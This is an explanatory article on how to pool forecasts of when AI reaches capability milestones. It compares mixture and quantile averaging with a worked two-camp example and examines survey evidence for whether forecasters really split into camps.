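# Should a pooled forecast of AI's arrival date have two peaks when forecasters split into camps?

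## Two ways to combine forecast dates, and how they part when forecasters split

People who study progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often forecast when AI will reach a given level of ability. Careful forecasters spread probability over many years instead of naming one, giving, for example, a 10% chance by 2030 and an even chance by 2040. A ministry deciding when new rules must be ready, or a foundation deciding how fast to spend its money, can do little with forty such forecasts. It wants a single forecast, so someone has to pool them, usually by taking some kind of average.

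The choice of method hardly matters when forecasters roughly agree, but it does matter when some expect the milestone within a few years and others expect it decades later. In autumn 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, moved his estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual ability) to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares two organised forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an "automated coder" in 2028. The LEAP panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with subject experts and people who have strong forecasting records, gives AGI a median date of 2050.

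Some of these forecasters are predicting different events, though. Lee describes an automated coder as one that takes over the coding inside an AI laboratory. The LEAP panel's AGI must beat top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Wording alone can move a date by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give the automation of every occupation a 50% chance until 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain why the gap is so large. An *arrival date* is therefore the date on which AI first meets one stated milestone, and anyone pooling two forecasts should first check that both refer to the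 same milestone.

Suppose the forecasters remain split into two camps. A *camp* is a group of forecasters whose probability distributions over dates resemble one another and differ markedly from those of another group. A pooler can average the probabilities that the camps give to each date, or average the dates at which the camps reach each cumulative probability. Both methods are standard, and they produce curves with the same mean, but the curves can have almost nothing else in common.

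### Reading a forecast of a date

Three descriptions of the same forecast turn up constantly, and the difference between the two averages lies in which of them gets averaged.

The *cumulative probability* F(x) is the chance that the milestone has arrived by date x. It rises from near zero towards 100% as x gets later. The *quantile function* Q(u) is the inverse of F. It gives the date by which the forecaster thinks the chance of arrival has reached u, so if F(2040) = 50%, then Q(50%) = 2040. The *density* f(x) is the slope of F at date x. A density of 0.06 per year means about a 6% chance of arrival in a one-year stretch around that date.

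The *median* is the date at which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The *mean* is the average date, weighted by probability. A *peak*, or mode, is a date at which the density is higher than at the dates just before and after it, and a curve can have several. A *dip* is the date of lowest density between two peaks. Forecasts of arrival dates tend to have a long tail to the right, since the milestone cannot come before today but might come very late. In such a curve the peak comes first, then the median, then the mean, sometimes many years apart, so "the forecast date" is ambiguous unless it is clear which of these is meant.

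### The two rules

Give each forecaster i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The *mixture* averages probabilities at a fixed date:

F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x)

Densities average in the same way, f(x) = Σ wᵢfᵢ(x). Statisticians also call this mixture the linear opinion pool. If two equally weighted forecasters give 60% and 20% to arrival by 2035, the mixture gives 40%. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, interpret wᵢ as the probability that forecaster i's distribution is the true one. A *camp weight* is the total weight of the forecasters in a camp.

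The *quantile average* works on dates at a fixed probability:

Q(u) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(u)

Under quantile averaging, if one forecaster reaches 50% in 2034 and the other in 2048, the pooled curve reaches 50% in 2041. This rule is also called the Vincent average, after a biologist who used it in the early 1900s (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*). *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) calls the mixture vertical averaging and the quantile average horizontal averaging. On a chart with dates along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side, the mixture takes the midpoint between two curves along a vertical line, and the quantile average takes it along a horizontal line.

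The quantile average is often easier to use. Experts often give only a few points, such as their 5%, 50% and 95% dates. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, points out that those three numbers can be averaged directly, while the mixture requires filling in the rest of each expert's curve first. But the quantile average has a problem when a forecaster gives, say, a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives. That forecaster's cumulative curve flattens out at 80%, so there is no date to average at the 90% level. Taylor and Meng assume curves that rise all the way for this sort of reason.

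### Two camps, worked through

Two invented camps of equal weight forecast the same milestone, measuring the wait from 1 January 2027. The short camp's median wait is 4 years and the long camp's is 25. Both forecasts are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows the ordinary bell curve, and both have a log-spread (the standard deviation of that logarithm) of 0.5. Each camp therefore gives roughly two chances in three that the wait is within a factor of 1.65 of its median, which is between 2.4 and 6.6 years for the short camp and between 15 and 41 for the long one. Both camps are certain that the milestone will arrive eventually.

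The mixture averages the two camps' probabilities for each date. By the end of 2031, five years in, the short camp gives 67.2% and the long camp 0.06%, so the mixture gives 34%. By the end of 2036, the short camp gives 96.7% and the long camp 3.3%, which average to 50%, so the mixture's median is ten years. Ten years is two and a half times the short camp's median of 4 years, and the long camp's median of 25 years is two and a half times ten, so the short camp is exactly as confident that the milestone will have arrived by then as the long camp is that it won't have.

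The quantile average takes the mean of the two camps' waits at each probability level. At the 25% level, the waits are 2.9 and 17.8 years, which average 10.3. At the 50% level, they are 4 and 25, which average 14.5. At the 75% level, they are 5.6 and 35.0, which average 20.3. Averaging at every level produces another lognormal curve, with a median of 14.5 years and the same log-spread of 0.5.

| | Short camp | Long camp | Mixture | Quantile average |
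|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | early 2030 | mid-2046 | early 2030 and early 2046 | spring 2038 |
| Dip | none | none | early 2038 | none |
| Median wait | 4 years | 25 years | 10 years | 14.5 years |
| Mean wait | 4.5 years | 28.3 years | 16.4 years | 16.4 years |
| Standard deviation | 2.4 years | 15.1 years | 16.1 years | 8.8 years |
| Middle 90% of probability | late 2028 to early 2036 | end of 2037 to late 2083 | early 2029 to mid-2074 | spring 2033 to end of 2059 |
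| Arrival by end of 2031 | 67% | 0.1% | 34% | 1.7% |
| Arrival by end of 2036 | 97% | 3% | 50% | 23% |
| Arrival within 2036–2040 | 5% | 10% | 7% | 30% |

The mixture has two peaks, the second much lower than the first. Probability accumulates at about 11% a year at the early peak, because the short camp puts its entire half of the pooled probability into a few years. The rate then falls to 1.4% a year at the dip and rises to only 1.8% at the late peak, about 30% higher than at the dip.

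The quantile average has a single peak in April 2038, about four weeks after the mixture's dip. A single peak that lies between the camps' own peaks is a *compromise peak*. This one is oddly placed, because neither camp puts much probability near that date. The short camp puts 98% of its probability before it, and the long camp puts 94% after it. The quantile average gives 6.2% to the calendar year 2038, although the short camp gives that year only 0.8% and the long camp 2.1%.

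The bottom row of the table shows the same feature on a larger scale. Neither camp gives more than about 10% to the five years from 2036 to 2040, but the quantile average gives them 30%. The mixture can't do this, because its probability for any period is an average of the forecasters' own probabilities for that period. The quantile average keeps its *cumulative* probabilities between those of the camps (23% by the end of 2036, against 97% and 3%), but its probability for a period between two dates can fall outside the camps' range. A planner deciding whether protection is needed by the end of 2031 would see a one in three chance of AI arriving by then under the mixture, and one in sixty under the quantile average.

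The compromise peak falls so close to the dip partly because of the numbers used here. With a long-camp median of 30 years instead of 25, the dip comes in December 2038 and the compromise peak in March 2040, still in the trough but no longer at the bottom.

### Why one curve peaks where the other dips

If Z is a draw from the standard bell curve, the short camp's waiting time is 4 × e^(0.5Z) and the long camp's is 25 × e^(0.5Z). At any probability level, both formulas use the same value of Z, so averaging the two waits gives ½(4 + 25) × e^(0.5Z), or 14.5 × e^(0.5Z). The quantile average therefore has the same shape as both camps' curves, with a scale between theirs.

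This holds for any *location-scale family*, a set of curves that differ only by shifting and stretching. Bell curves are one such family, and lognormal curves with a common log-spread are another. Genest (1992), in *Vincentization Revisited*, studied the quantile average as the method that preserves a common shape of this kind. If both camps' curves have one peak and belong to the same family, then the quantile average has one peak as well, however far apart the camps stand. (If the two log-spreads differed, the quantile average would no longer be lognormal.)

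Taylor and Meng compare the two methods using two bell curves, centred at −0.15 and 0.15, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mixture has two peaks. The quantile average is a single bell curve with the same standard deviation, centred at 0, where the mixture dips. Fakoor and colleagues use bell curves of unequal width, centred at 1 and 3 with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.5, and vary the weights. Their quantile average always has one peak, which moves from one curve to the other as the weight shifts.

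The density of the quantile average has a formula of its own, which makes the oddity plainer:

1 / f(Q(u)) = Σ wᵢ / fᵢ(Qᵢ(u))

The quantile average's density at level u is the harmonic mean of the forecasters' densities, each taken at that forecaster's own date for level u. At the median, for example, the short camp's date is the end of 2030, where its density is 0.199 per year, and the long camp's date is the end of 2051, where its density is 0.032. The harmonic mean of the two is 0.055, which is the quantile average's density at its own median, mid-2041. This calculation doesn't use either camp's density at mid-2041. The mixture averages those densities, so it is low at any date both camps think unlikely.

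### Same mean, different spread

The two pools in the example have the same mean, 16.4 years, and this is no accident of the numbers. The mean of any curve equals the average of its dates taken over all probability levels. It makes no difference whether one averages the camps' dates level by level and then averages over levels, or finds each camp's mean first and averages those. The mixture's mean is also the weighted average of the camps' means. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prove this for equal weights, along with a second general fact: the quantile average has the lower variance. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The two pools tie when all the forecasts are identical.)

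The two pools differ in how a random date is drawn from them. Each draw from the mixture comes from one camp's curve, chosen by coin toss, so half the draws cluster around 2030 and the other half scatter over the middle of the century. Each draw from the quantile average is the midpoint between the two camps' dates at a randomly chosen probability level, so it always combines both camps.

That coin toss accounts for much of the mixture's width. If forecaster i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and μ is the pooled mean, the mixture's variance is

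Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the average of the forecasters' own variances and measures *within-forecaster spread*, the uncertainty each forecaster states. The second measures *between-forecaster spread*, the variation among their central dates. In the example, within-forecaster spread accounts for 45% of the mixture's variance and between-forecaster spread for 55%. The quantile average drops the between-forecaster part. Whether it should be dropped depends on what the camps disagree about.

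The literature contains a slip about how much within-forecaster spread survives. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, compare the two rules in a table, which gives the quantile average's variance as Σ wᵢσᵢ² whenever all the forecasts come from one location-scale family. That is right only if the standard deviations are equal. For bell curves the correct figure takes two lines. Forecaster i's date at level u is

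Qᵢ(u) = μᵢ + σᵢz(u),

where z(u) is the standard bell curve's value at that level, and so the quantile average is

Q(u) = Σ wᵢμᵢ + (Σ wᵢσᵢ) z(u).

This is a bell curve whose standard deviation is the weighted average of the individual standard deviations, Σ wᵢσᵢ. Its variance is therefore (Σ wᵢσᵢ)², which is smaller than Σ wᵢσᵢ² unless all the σᵢ are the same. A figure caption in the same article correctly gives 7.5 as the standard deviation when bell curves with standard deviations of 10 and 5 are pooled, while the table's formula would give 7.9.

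Cooke proves more generally that, with equal weights, the quantile average's variance never exceeds the average of the individual variances, and equals it only when the curves have the same standard deviation and shape. The lognormal camps share a shape, so the rule for bell curves also applies to them. Their standard deviations of 2.4 and 15.1 years average to 8.8, the figure in the table above, whereas the formula in Howerton and colleagues would give 10.8.

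Cooke also shows that the quantile average's variance does not depend on the forecasters' means. If the long camp's whole curve moves twenty years later without stretching, the mixture's standard deviation rises from 16.1 to 24.4 years. The quantile average moves ten years later but keeps the same width, so its width does not reflect the larger gap between the camps.

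## Finding out whether AI forecasters really form camps

The worked example assumed two camps, but anyone pooling real forecasts has to check for them. A camp is a cluster of people, and two other patterns are easy to mistake for camps. The first, which surveys show more often, is clusters of answers about one fixed year, with many respondents near 0% and many near 100%. The second is a pooled curve of dates with two peaks. Each of these three patterns can occur without the other two.

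### Camps, split answers and double peaks

Forecasters can form real camps even when the pooled curve has only one peak. If the long camp's median wait were 8 years instead of 25, there would still be two distinct groups, but their forecasts would be too close together for the mixture to have two peaks. A survey can also miss camps if it asks about the wrong year. Both camps in the example put the probability of arrival by the end of 2100 above 98%, so a chart of their answers for that year would show a single cluster near 100%.

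A pooled forecast can also have two peaks when all the forecasters agree. Suppose they all think that today's methods will either succeed within a few years or fail, and that failure would mean decades of new research. Each forecaster's curve then has two peaks, and so does any average of the curves.

Split answers are the easiest pattern to misread, because they can appear when there are no camps. A thousand forecasters might each have a lognormal curve with the same log-spread as before, 0.5, while their median waits vary smoothly around ten years, with a log-spread of 1. More of them would have medians within, say, 20% of ten years than within 20% of 4 or of 25. If a survey asked them all how likely arrival is by the end of 2036, 26% would give a probability below 10%, another 26% would give one above 90%, and only 10% would give one between 40% and 60%. A chart of these answers would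 look polarised, but the mixture of all thousand curves is another lognormal with a single peak, in late 2029.

This happens because a question about a fixed year turns a date into something close to a yes or a no. Write s for the log-spread within each forecaster and t for the log-spread of the medians across forecasters. For the year in the middle of the range, a forecaster's answer is

p = Φ((t/s) × Z),

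where Z is the forecaster's place among the others, in standard units, and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If t equals s, every answer from 0% to 100% is equally common. If t is larger, the answers pile up at both ends, and if it is smaller, they gather in the middle. Two piles therefore show that forecasters differ from one another by more than each of them is unsure, which can be true with or without camps.

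The size of each pile also depends on the year in the question. For the end of 2030, 61% of the same thousand forecasters answer below 10% and 6% answer above 90%. For the end of 2051, 6% answer below 10% and 61% answer above 90%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest body of evidence comes from the AI Impacts surveys. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Some questions covered AI that could do all tasks, and others covered AI that could do all occupations, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. Half the respondents gave probabilities for three set years, and the other half gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and pooled the curves.

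In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) plotted these respondents' probabilities for particular years. For full automation of labour by 2040 or 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a few gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, he found one big cluster near 0 and another near 1, and called opinion "extremely polarised". A majority were nearly certain that full automation would happen by 2500, while a few gave lower probabilities. For automation of all tasks, he found no strong split in any year.

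He inferred the split from histograms and ran no formal test. The thousand imaginary forecasters produce the same sequence of histograms, which goes from a low peak with a tail, to two peaks, to a high peak with a tail. His histograms therefore fit a smooth range of opinion as well as they fit camps.

Two features of the data further weaken the case for camps. First, respondents who received set years for full automation of labour gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, or 2073 at the latest, so the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 come from fitted curves rather than direct answers. Second, the form of the question strongly affected the answers. Among researchers who gave years, the median respondent saw a 50% chance of full automation of labour within 70 years, and at least 15% saw that chance within 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median respondent saw only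 a 10% chance within 50 years. Because the forms were assigned at random, a histogram that combines both groups will contain some splitting unrelated to schools of thought. Plotting the groups separately would show how much of the splitting comes from the form of the question.

Adamczewski also tried pooling the forecasts by taking the median of the respondents' probabilities at each date. The survey's original analysts had used the mixture, which takes the mean.

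| Pool | Question | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | All tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean of probabilities | All occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median of probabilities | Both questions together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

These rows do not show the effect of the median alone, because the last one also combines the two questions and uses more flexible curves. The original analysts' date for a 50% chance on all occupations was 2116, slightly later than in Adamczewski's table. With the question and the type of curve held fixed, he found that the median pool starts later than the mean pool, ends earlier, and is always more concentrated. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

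The median pool is nearly useless for finding camps. If 60 of 100 forecasters belonged to the short camp, the middle answer at every date would come from that camp, and the pooled curve would show almost nothing of the other 40 forecasters' views. Adamczewski's chart partly makes up for this by shading the middle half of the individual curves. For 2048, that band runs from 1% to 60%.

He could not meaningfully average the dates. For full automation of labour, a few respondents gave such enormous numbers that the mean number of years to a 50% chance was about 784,000, while the median was 70.

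Other rounds of the survey look more like a continuum. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that almost every combination of date and probability for the all-tasks milestone has at least one researcher who roughly endorses it. AI Impacts announced the results of the December 2024 round in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the 50% date for all tasks was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, and is now 2042. Pooled dates like these cannot show whether forecasters form camps, because two camps and one broad crowd can have the same middle.

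The sample matters more here. The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses for authors from six leading publication venues, and about 10% replied. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. If there is a camp that expects AI soon, those companies are an obvious place to look for it, and the survey would make it look smaller than it is.

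### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The LEAP panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then forecast when this would happen, assuming it does. The median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

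The years 2039 and 2065 are points on a typical expert's own curve, not the positions of an early group and a late group. They measure the spread within one forecaster's view, so we can't use them to work out how far apart the experts are. They also leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees before 2100. Someone who held exactly these median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

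*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the better source on disagreement between experts. It analyses the panel's first three waves, with 339 experts, and attributes 51% of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to individual forecasters' own uncertainty. Those percentages cover all the questions in the three waves that let people state their uncertainty, such as the share of American work hours that AI will assist. They do not cover the AGI date, because that question came in a later wave.

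A roughly even split is equally consistent with camps and with a continuum. The split is 45 to 55 in the two-camp example, and it is exactly even, on the logarithmic scale, in any population without camps where s equals t.

Other results from the panel are evidence against camps. Experts estimated the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81%, a quarter gave less than 30%, and half gave answers in between, where sharp polarisation would leave few people. Murphy and colleagues also found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. In the 2026 wave, the median AGI date among superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047, only three years before the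 experts' median of 2050.

Interviews suggest a division that such broad categories could hide. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at frontier laboratories about explosive growth, in which AI speeds up its own development. But 25 interviews can't establish how common each view is, and views on explosive growth don't show how likely each researcher considers different arrival dates. The heads of the AI companies are the clearest candidates for a separate group. Murphy and colleagues report that these executives predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the panel rejected dates that early.

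### The published curves of individual forecasters

A few well-known forecasters have published full probability curves, so we can check directly whether they overlap. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces three from 2023, by Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Each curve gives probabilities for the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Ord observes that the curves have the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlap a lot despite very different medians. He adds that a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast.

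Since then Kokotajlo's curve has moved later and Erdil's earlier, so the outer two are closer together. Kokotajlo's median for the remote-jobs milestone was once 2027. His newer curve has a median of 2030, but it is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the three-year difference doesn't show exactly how far he has moved. He also moved back towards earlier dates in early 2026. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is now 2045.

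Less extreme forecasts fill the gap between them. Ord gives his own curve and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median, and the blogger Scott Alexander gives his dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80%: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Patel | Learns on the job as well as a human, for any white-collar work | 2032 | |
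| Alexander | Can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 50%: 2027 to 2045 |
| Ord | Could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80%: 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | |

Neighboring medians are two to seven years apart, with no large gap in the middle. Five people who chose to publish are far too few to show whether forecasters form camps, and they are not forecasting the same event. The widths of their forecasts are more informative. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his 80% range includes Erdil's median. Measured from 2026, his 10%, 50% and 90% points are about 1, 4 and more than 25 years away. On the logarithmic scale, that range is two to three times as wide as either camp's in the worked example. Alexander's middle 50% alone covers most of the distance between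 the supposed camps.

### How false camps arise

The simplest way to create a false camp is to pool forecasts of different events. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Those who said it already exists have a different idea of what counts as AGI, and on a chart of dates they would look like extreme optimists. Economic milestones carry a similar risk. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they have different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of different views on the pace of AI progress. Two economists could therefore expect the same AI systems in the same year and still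 give dates decades apart for an economic milestone.

Wording can split forecasts even when the milestones are nearly the same. In the published 2023 results, the forecast date was 2047 for AI that can do all tasks and 2116 for AI that can do all occupations. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* argues that this contrast makes no sense, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that occupations are just bundles of tasks. But the tasks question also told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the occupations question came after a run of questions on particular jobs. Anyone who pooled the answers as if they came from one question would find an early group and a late group in a single population of researchers.

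Whether a question asks for a year or a probability has a similar effect. For the job of retail salesperson, about 85% of respondents who gave years put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier. Of those who gave probabilities, only about half put the chance at 50% or more by 2043.

The LEAP panel's 2025 report had a different problem with wording. It first gave 23% as the average expert's probability that AI progress would be rapid by 2030. But panelists had predicted what share of the panel would describe progress as rapid, so the figure wasn't a probability of rapid progress. A panelist could be quite certain that the share would be 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected the wording, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

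Forecasters can appear to form camps because of how they were recruited and when they were asked, and the two causes often occur together. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, compares five groups of forecasters, three of which used the same definition of AGI. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, in January 2025, gave it a 25% chance by 2027. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gave about the same chance by 2029 when they answered in 2023. A group of 33 superforecasters did not reach 25% until 2047. That looks like two camps about twenty years apart, but the 33 answered in 2022, before ChatGPT led many people to shorten their estimates. The other two groups also attract people with a particular interest in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers can also lean towards early dates, since optimists about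 the field may be over-represented among them. Some projects recruit opposing sides on purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute once brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the risk that AI poses to humanity, and a group chosen that way can't show how common either view is.

Copying is harder to spot. Patel described his own uncertainty with a curve that Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours had drawn as an illustration. That is a reasonable way to state a view, but a pool that includes both men counts the same curve twice. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, also worked on the forecast for AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, so Samotsvety's forecast and Kokotajlo's are not fully independent either. If twenty people take their dates from one persuasive essay, the chart will show a tight cluster of twenty forecasts based on about as much evidence as one.

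### What a statistical test can add

The usual formal check is the dip test, which the statisticians J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the sample's cumulative curve and the closest cumulative curve of a one-peaked distribution. The p-value is the probability that a sample from a flat distribution, generally the hardest one-peaked case to tell from two peaks, would have a dip at least that large. With n forecasters, where n is at least 100, a dip above roughly 0.5/√n is significant at the 5% level.

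If a small group makes up a share p of the sample, and the gap between it and everyone else is much wider than the spread within either group, the dip is about p/2. The test can therefore detect the group only if it makes up at least about 1/√n of a sample of n people. That is about 5% of a panel of 339 and 2.5% of a survey of 1,580. Among 25 interviewees it would be around a fifth, though the formula is less reliable for so few.

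Real groups would overlap, which makes them much harder to detect. If two groups are equally large, the members' medians in each follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, and the centres are four standard deviations apart, the dip is about 0.046 and roughly 120 forecasters are enough to reach significance. At three standard deviations, the dip falls to 0.017 and about 900 forecasters are needed. In the worked example, with centres at 4 and 25 years, a gap of three standard deviations means that members' medians typically vary by a factor of 1.8 around their camp's centre. A panel the size of LEAP could easily miss camps that loose, so a non-significant result from it would not show that there is only one group.

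A significant result can also mislead. The test assumes that forecasters answer independently, which is false if they copy each other's opinions. People tend to give round answers, such as 2050 or "100 years", and these can produce false peaks. The choice of data matters most. The test would reject a single peak for the imaginary thousand forecasters, who have no camps, if it were applied to their answers about a fixed year. The right data are each forecaster's median wait for one milestone, on a logarithmic scale, collected at about the same time and with the same wording.

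Even two clear clusters of medians could arise because people understood the question in two different ways. If forecasters really form camps, the people who give early dates for one milestone should also give early dates for others. Checking this requires several forecasts from each person, so it can be done with LEAP's data but not with a single-question poll.

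## Finding out whether the mixture has two peaks

Even when forecasters form two camps, their mixture may have only one peak, because peaks that are close together merge. How far apart they must be to stay separate depends on how sure each camp is, how much weight each one gets, and whether the chart measures time in years.

### How far apart the camps must be

Take two equally weighted bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and let a be the distance from the midpoint between them to either centre. By symmetry the mixture is level at the midpoint, which must therefore be either the top of a single hump or the bottom of a dip. A bell curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its centre and upward beyond that. If a is greater than σ, both curves bend upward at the midpoint, and the mixture dips there. In symbols, the mixture's curvature at the midpoint has the same sign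 as

a²/σ² − 1.

The centres are 2a apart, so the mixture has two peaks only if that gap is more than 2σ. At exactly 2σ, it has one flat-topped peak. *bimodalitytest* (Schwaiger, Holzmann and Vollmer, 2013), a statistical software manual, uses this case as its example of a curve with one peak.

In the worked example, each camp's forecast is a bell curve on an axis of log-years, where 1 year is as far from 2 as 10 is from 20. Each curve's σ is the log-spread, 0.5. The centres are ln(25/4) = 1.83 apart, or 3.7σ, which is easily enough for two peaks. If the long camp's median were below 10.9 years instead of 25, the gap would be less than 2σ and the second peak would disappear.

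The 2σ rule can also be written in terms of variance. With two equal camps, between-forecaster spread contributes a² to the mixture's variance and within-forecaster spread contributes σ². The between-forecaster share is

a² / (a² + σ²),

which is more than one half exactly when a is greater than σ. Two such camps therefore produce two peaks when disagreement makes up more than half of the total variance.

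In the LEAP panel, disagreement made up 51% of the variance. If the panel were two equal camps, their centres would be only 2.04σ apart, and each peak would be about 0.1% higher than the dip, too little to notice on a chart. The bigger problem with applying the rule to the panel is that it assumes two camps. If opinions lie along a continuum, disagreement can account for almost any share of the variance without creating a second peak. On the logarithmic scale, disagreement accounts for 80% of the variance among the thousand imaginary forecasters, whose mixture has one peak, and 77% for the two camps, whose mixture has two.

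### When one camp is smaller

A small camp has to stand further away to be visible, because the larger camp's curve is still falling steeply where the small camp's begins to rise. Put the larger camp's centre at 0 and the smaller one's at D, measured in units of σ, and give the smaller camp weight w. At a point u between the two centres, the mixture is rising only if

w / (1 − w) > [u / (D − u)] × e^(D²/2 − Du).

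Beyond the larger camp's peak, the right-hand side falls to a minimum where u(D − u) = 1, then rises. For a separation of 3σ, the minimum is 0.24, at u = 2.62. The smaller camp therefore needs at least 0.24 times the larger camp's weight, or 19.3% of the total, to produce a second peak.

Hajo Holzmann and Sebastian Vollmer give a general condition in *A likelihood ratio test for bimodality in two-component mixtures* (2008). With d = D/2, the mixture has two peaks if d is greater than 1 and

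|ln((1 − w)/w)| < 2d√(d² − 1) − 2 ln(d + √(d² − 1)).

At d = 1.5 the right-hand side is 1.43, so for the mixture to have two peaks, the larger camp can have at most 4.18 times the weight of the smaller. The smaller camp's minimum share is therefore again 19.3%.

| Gap between centres | Smallest weight that gives two peaks | Disagreement's share of variance at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5σ | 38% | 60% |
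| 3σ | 19% | 58% |
| 3.5σ | 6% | 42% |
| 4σ | 1.3% | 18% |

The last column shows why the one-half rule works only for equal camps. A tiny, distant camp can add a peak while contributing little to the variance, and two camps of moderately unequal size can produce only one peak even when disagreement accounts for 55% of it.

Camps can also differ in how sure they are, which gives their bell curves different standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂. Javad Behboodian proved in 1970 that no choice of weights gives two peaks if the gap between the means is at most twice the smaller standard deviation. Isidore Eisenberger had shown in 1964 that some choice of weights gives two peaks if the squared gap exceeds 8σ₁²σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the mixture can't have two peaks when the gap is 2 or less, but it can with suitable weights when the gap is more than about 2.5. Surajit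 Ray and Bruce Lindsay (2005) extended the theory to several quantities at once, where a mixture of two bell curves can have three peaks, though for a single arrival date it can have at most two.

### Years or log-years

When the curves are skewed, the number of peaks can depend on the axis used to plot the forecast. Suppose both camps in the worked example become less certain, and their log-spreads widen from 0.5 to 0.7. Plotted against log-years, the mixture still has two peaks, at waits of about 4.3 and 23 years, each 22% higher than the dip at ten years. Plotted against years, it has only one peak, in mid-2029.

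A fixed step along the log axis covers more calendar time at longer waits, so the probability around 23 years looks like a hump on that axis. Per calendar year, the probability there is only 1.3%, compared with 2.4% at ten years.

If the camps' forecasts are lognormal curves with the same log-spread, counting peaks in years is the same as reweighting the camps and counting peaks in log-years. Going from log-years to years divides the density at each wait by the length of that wait, which moves all the curves earlier by the same factor and divides each camp's weight by its median. Two equal camps with medians of 4 and 25 years therefore get weights of 86% and 14%. At a log-spread of 0.5, the smaller camp needs only 3.9% of the weight to produce its own peak, so both axes show two peaks. At 0.7 it needs 34%, so the late peak disappears from the chart in years but not from the one in log-years.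 The two axes show different numbers of peaks at any log-spread between about 0.58 and 0.92.

The reweighting also makes early camps much easier to see on an axis of years. At the original log-spread of 0.5, the long camp needs 20% of the pool to produce a visible late peak, while the short camp needs less than 1% to produce an early one.

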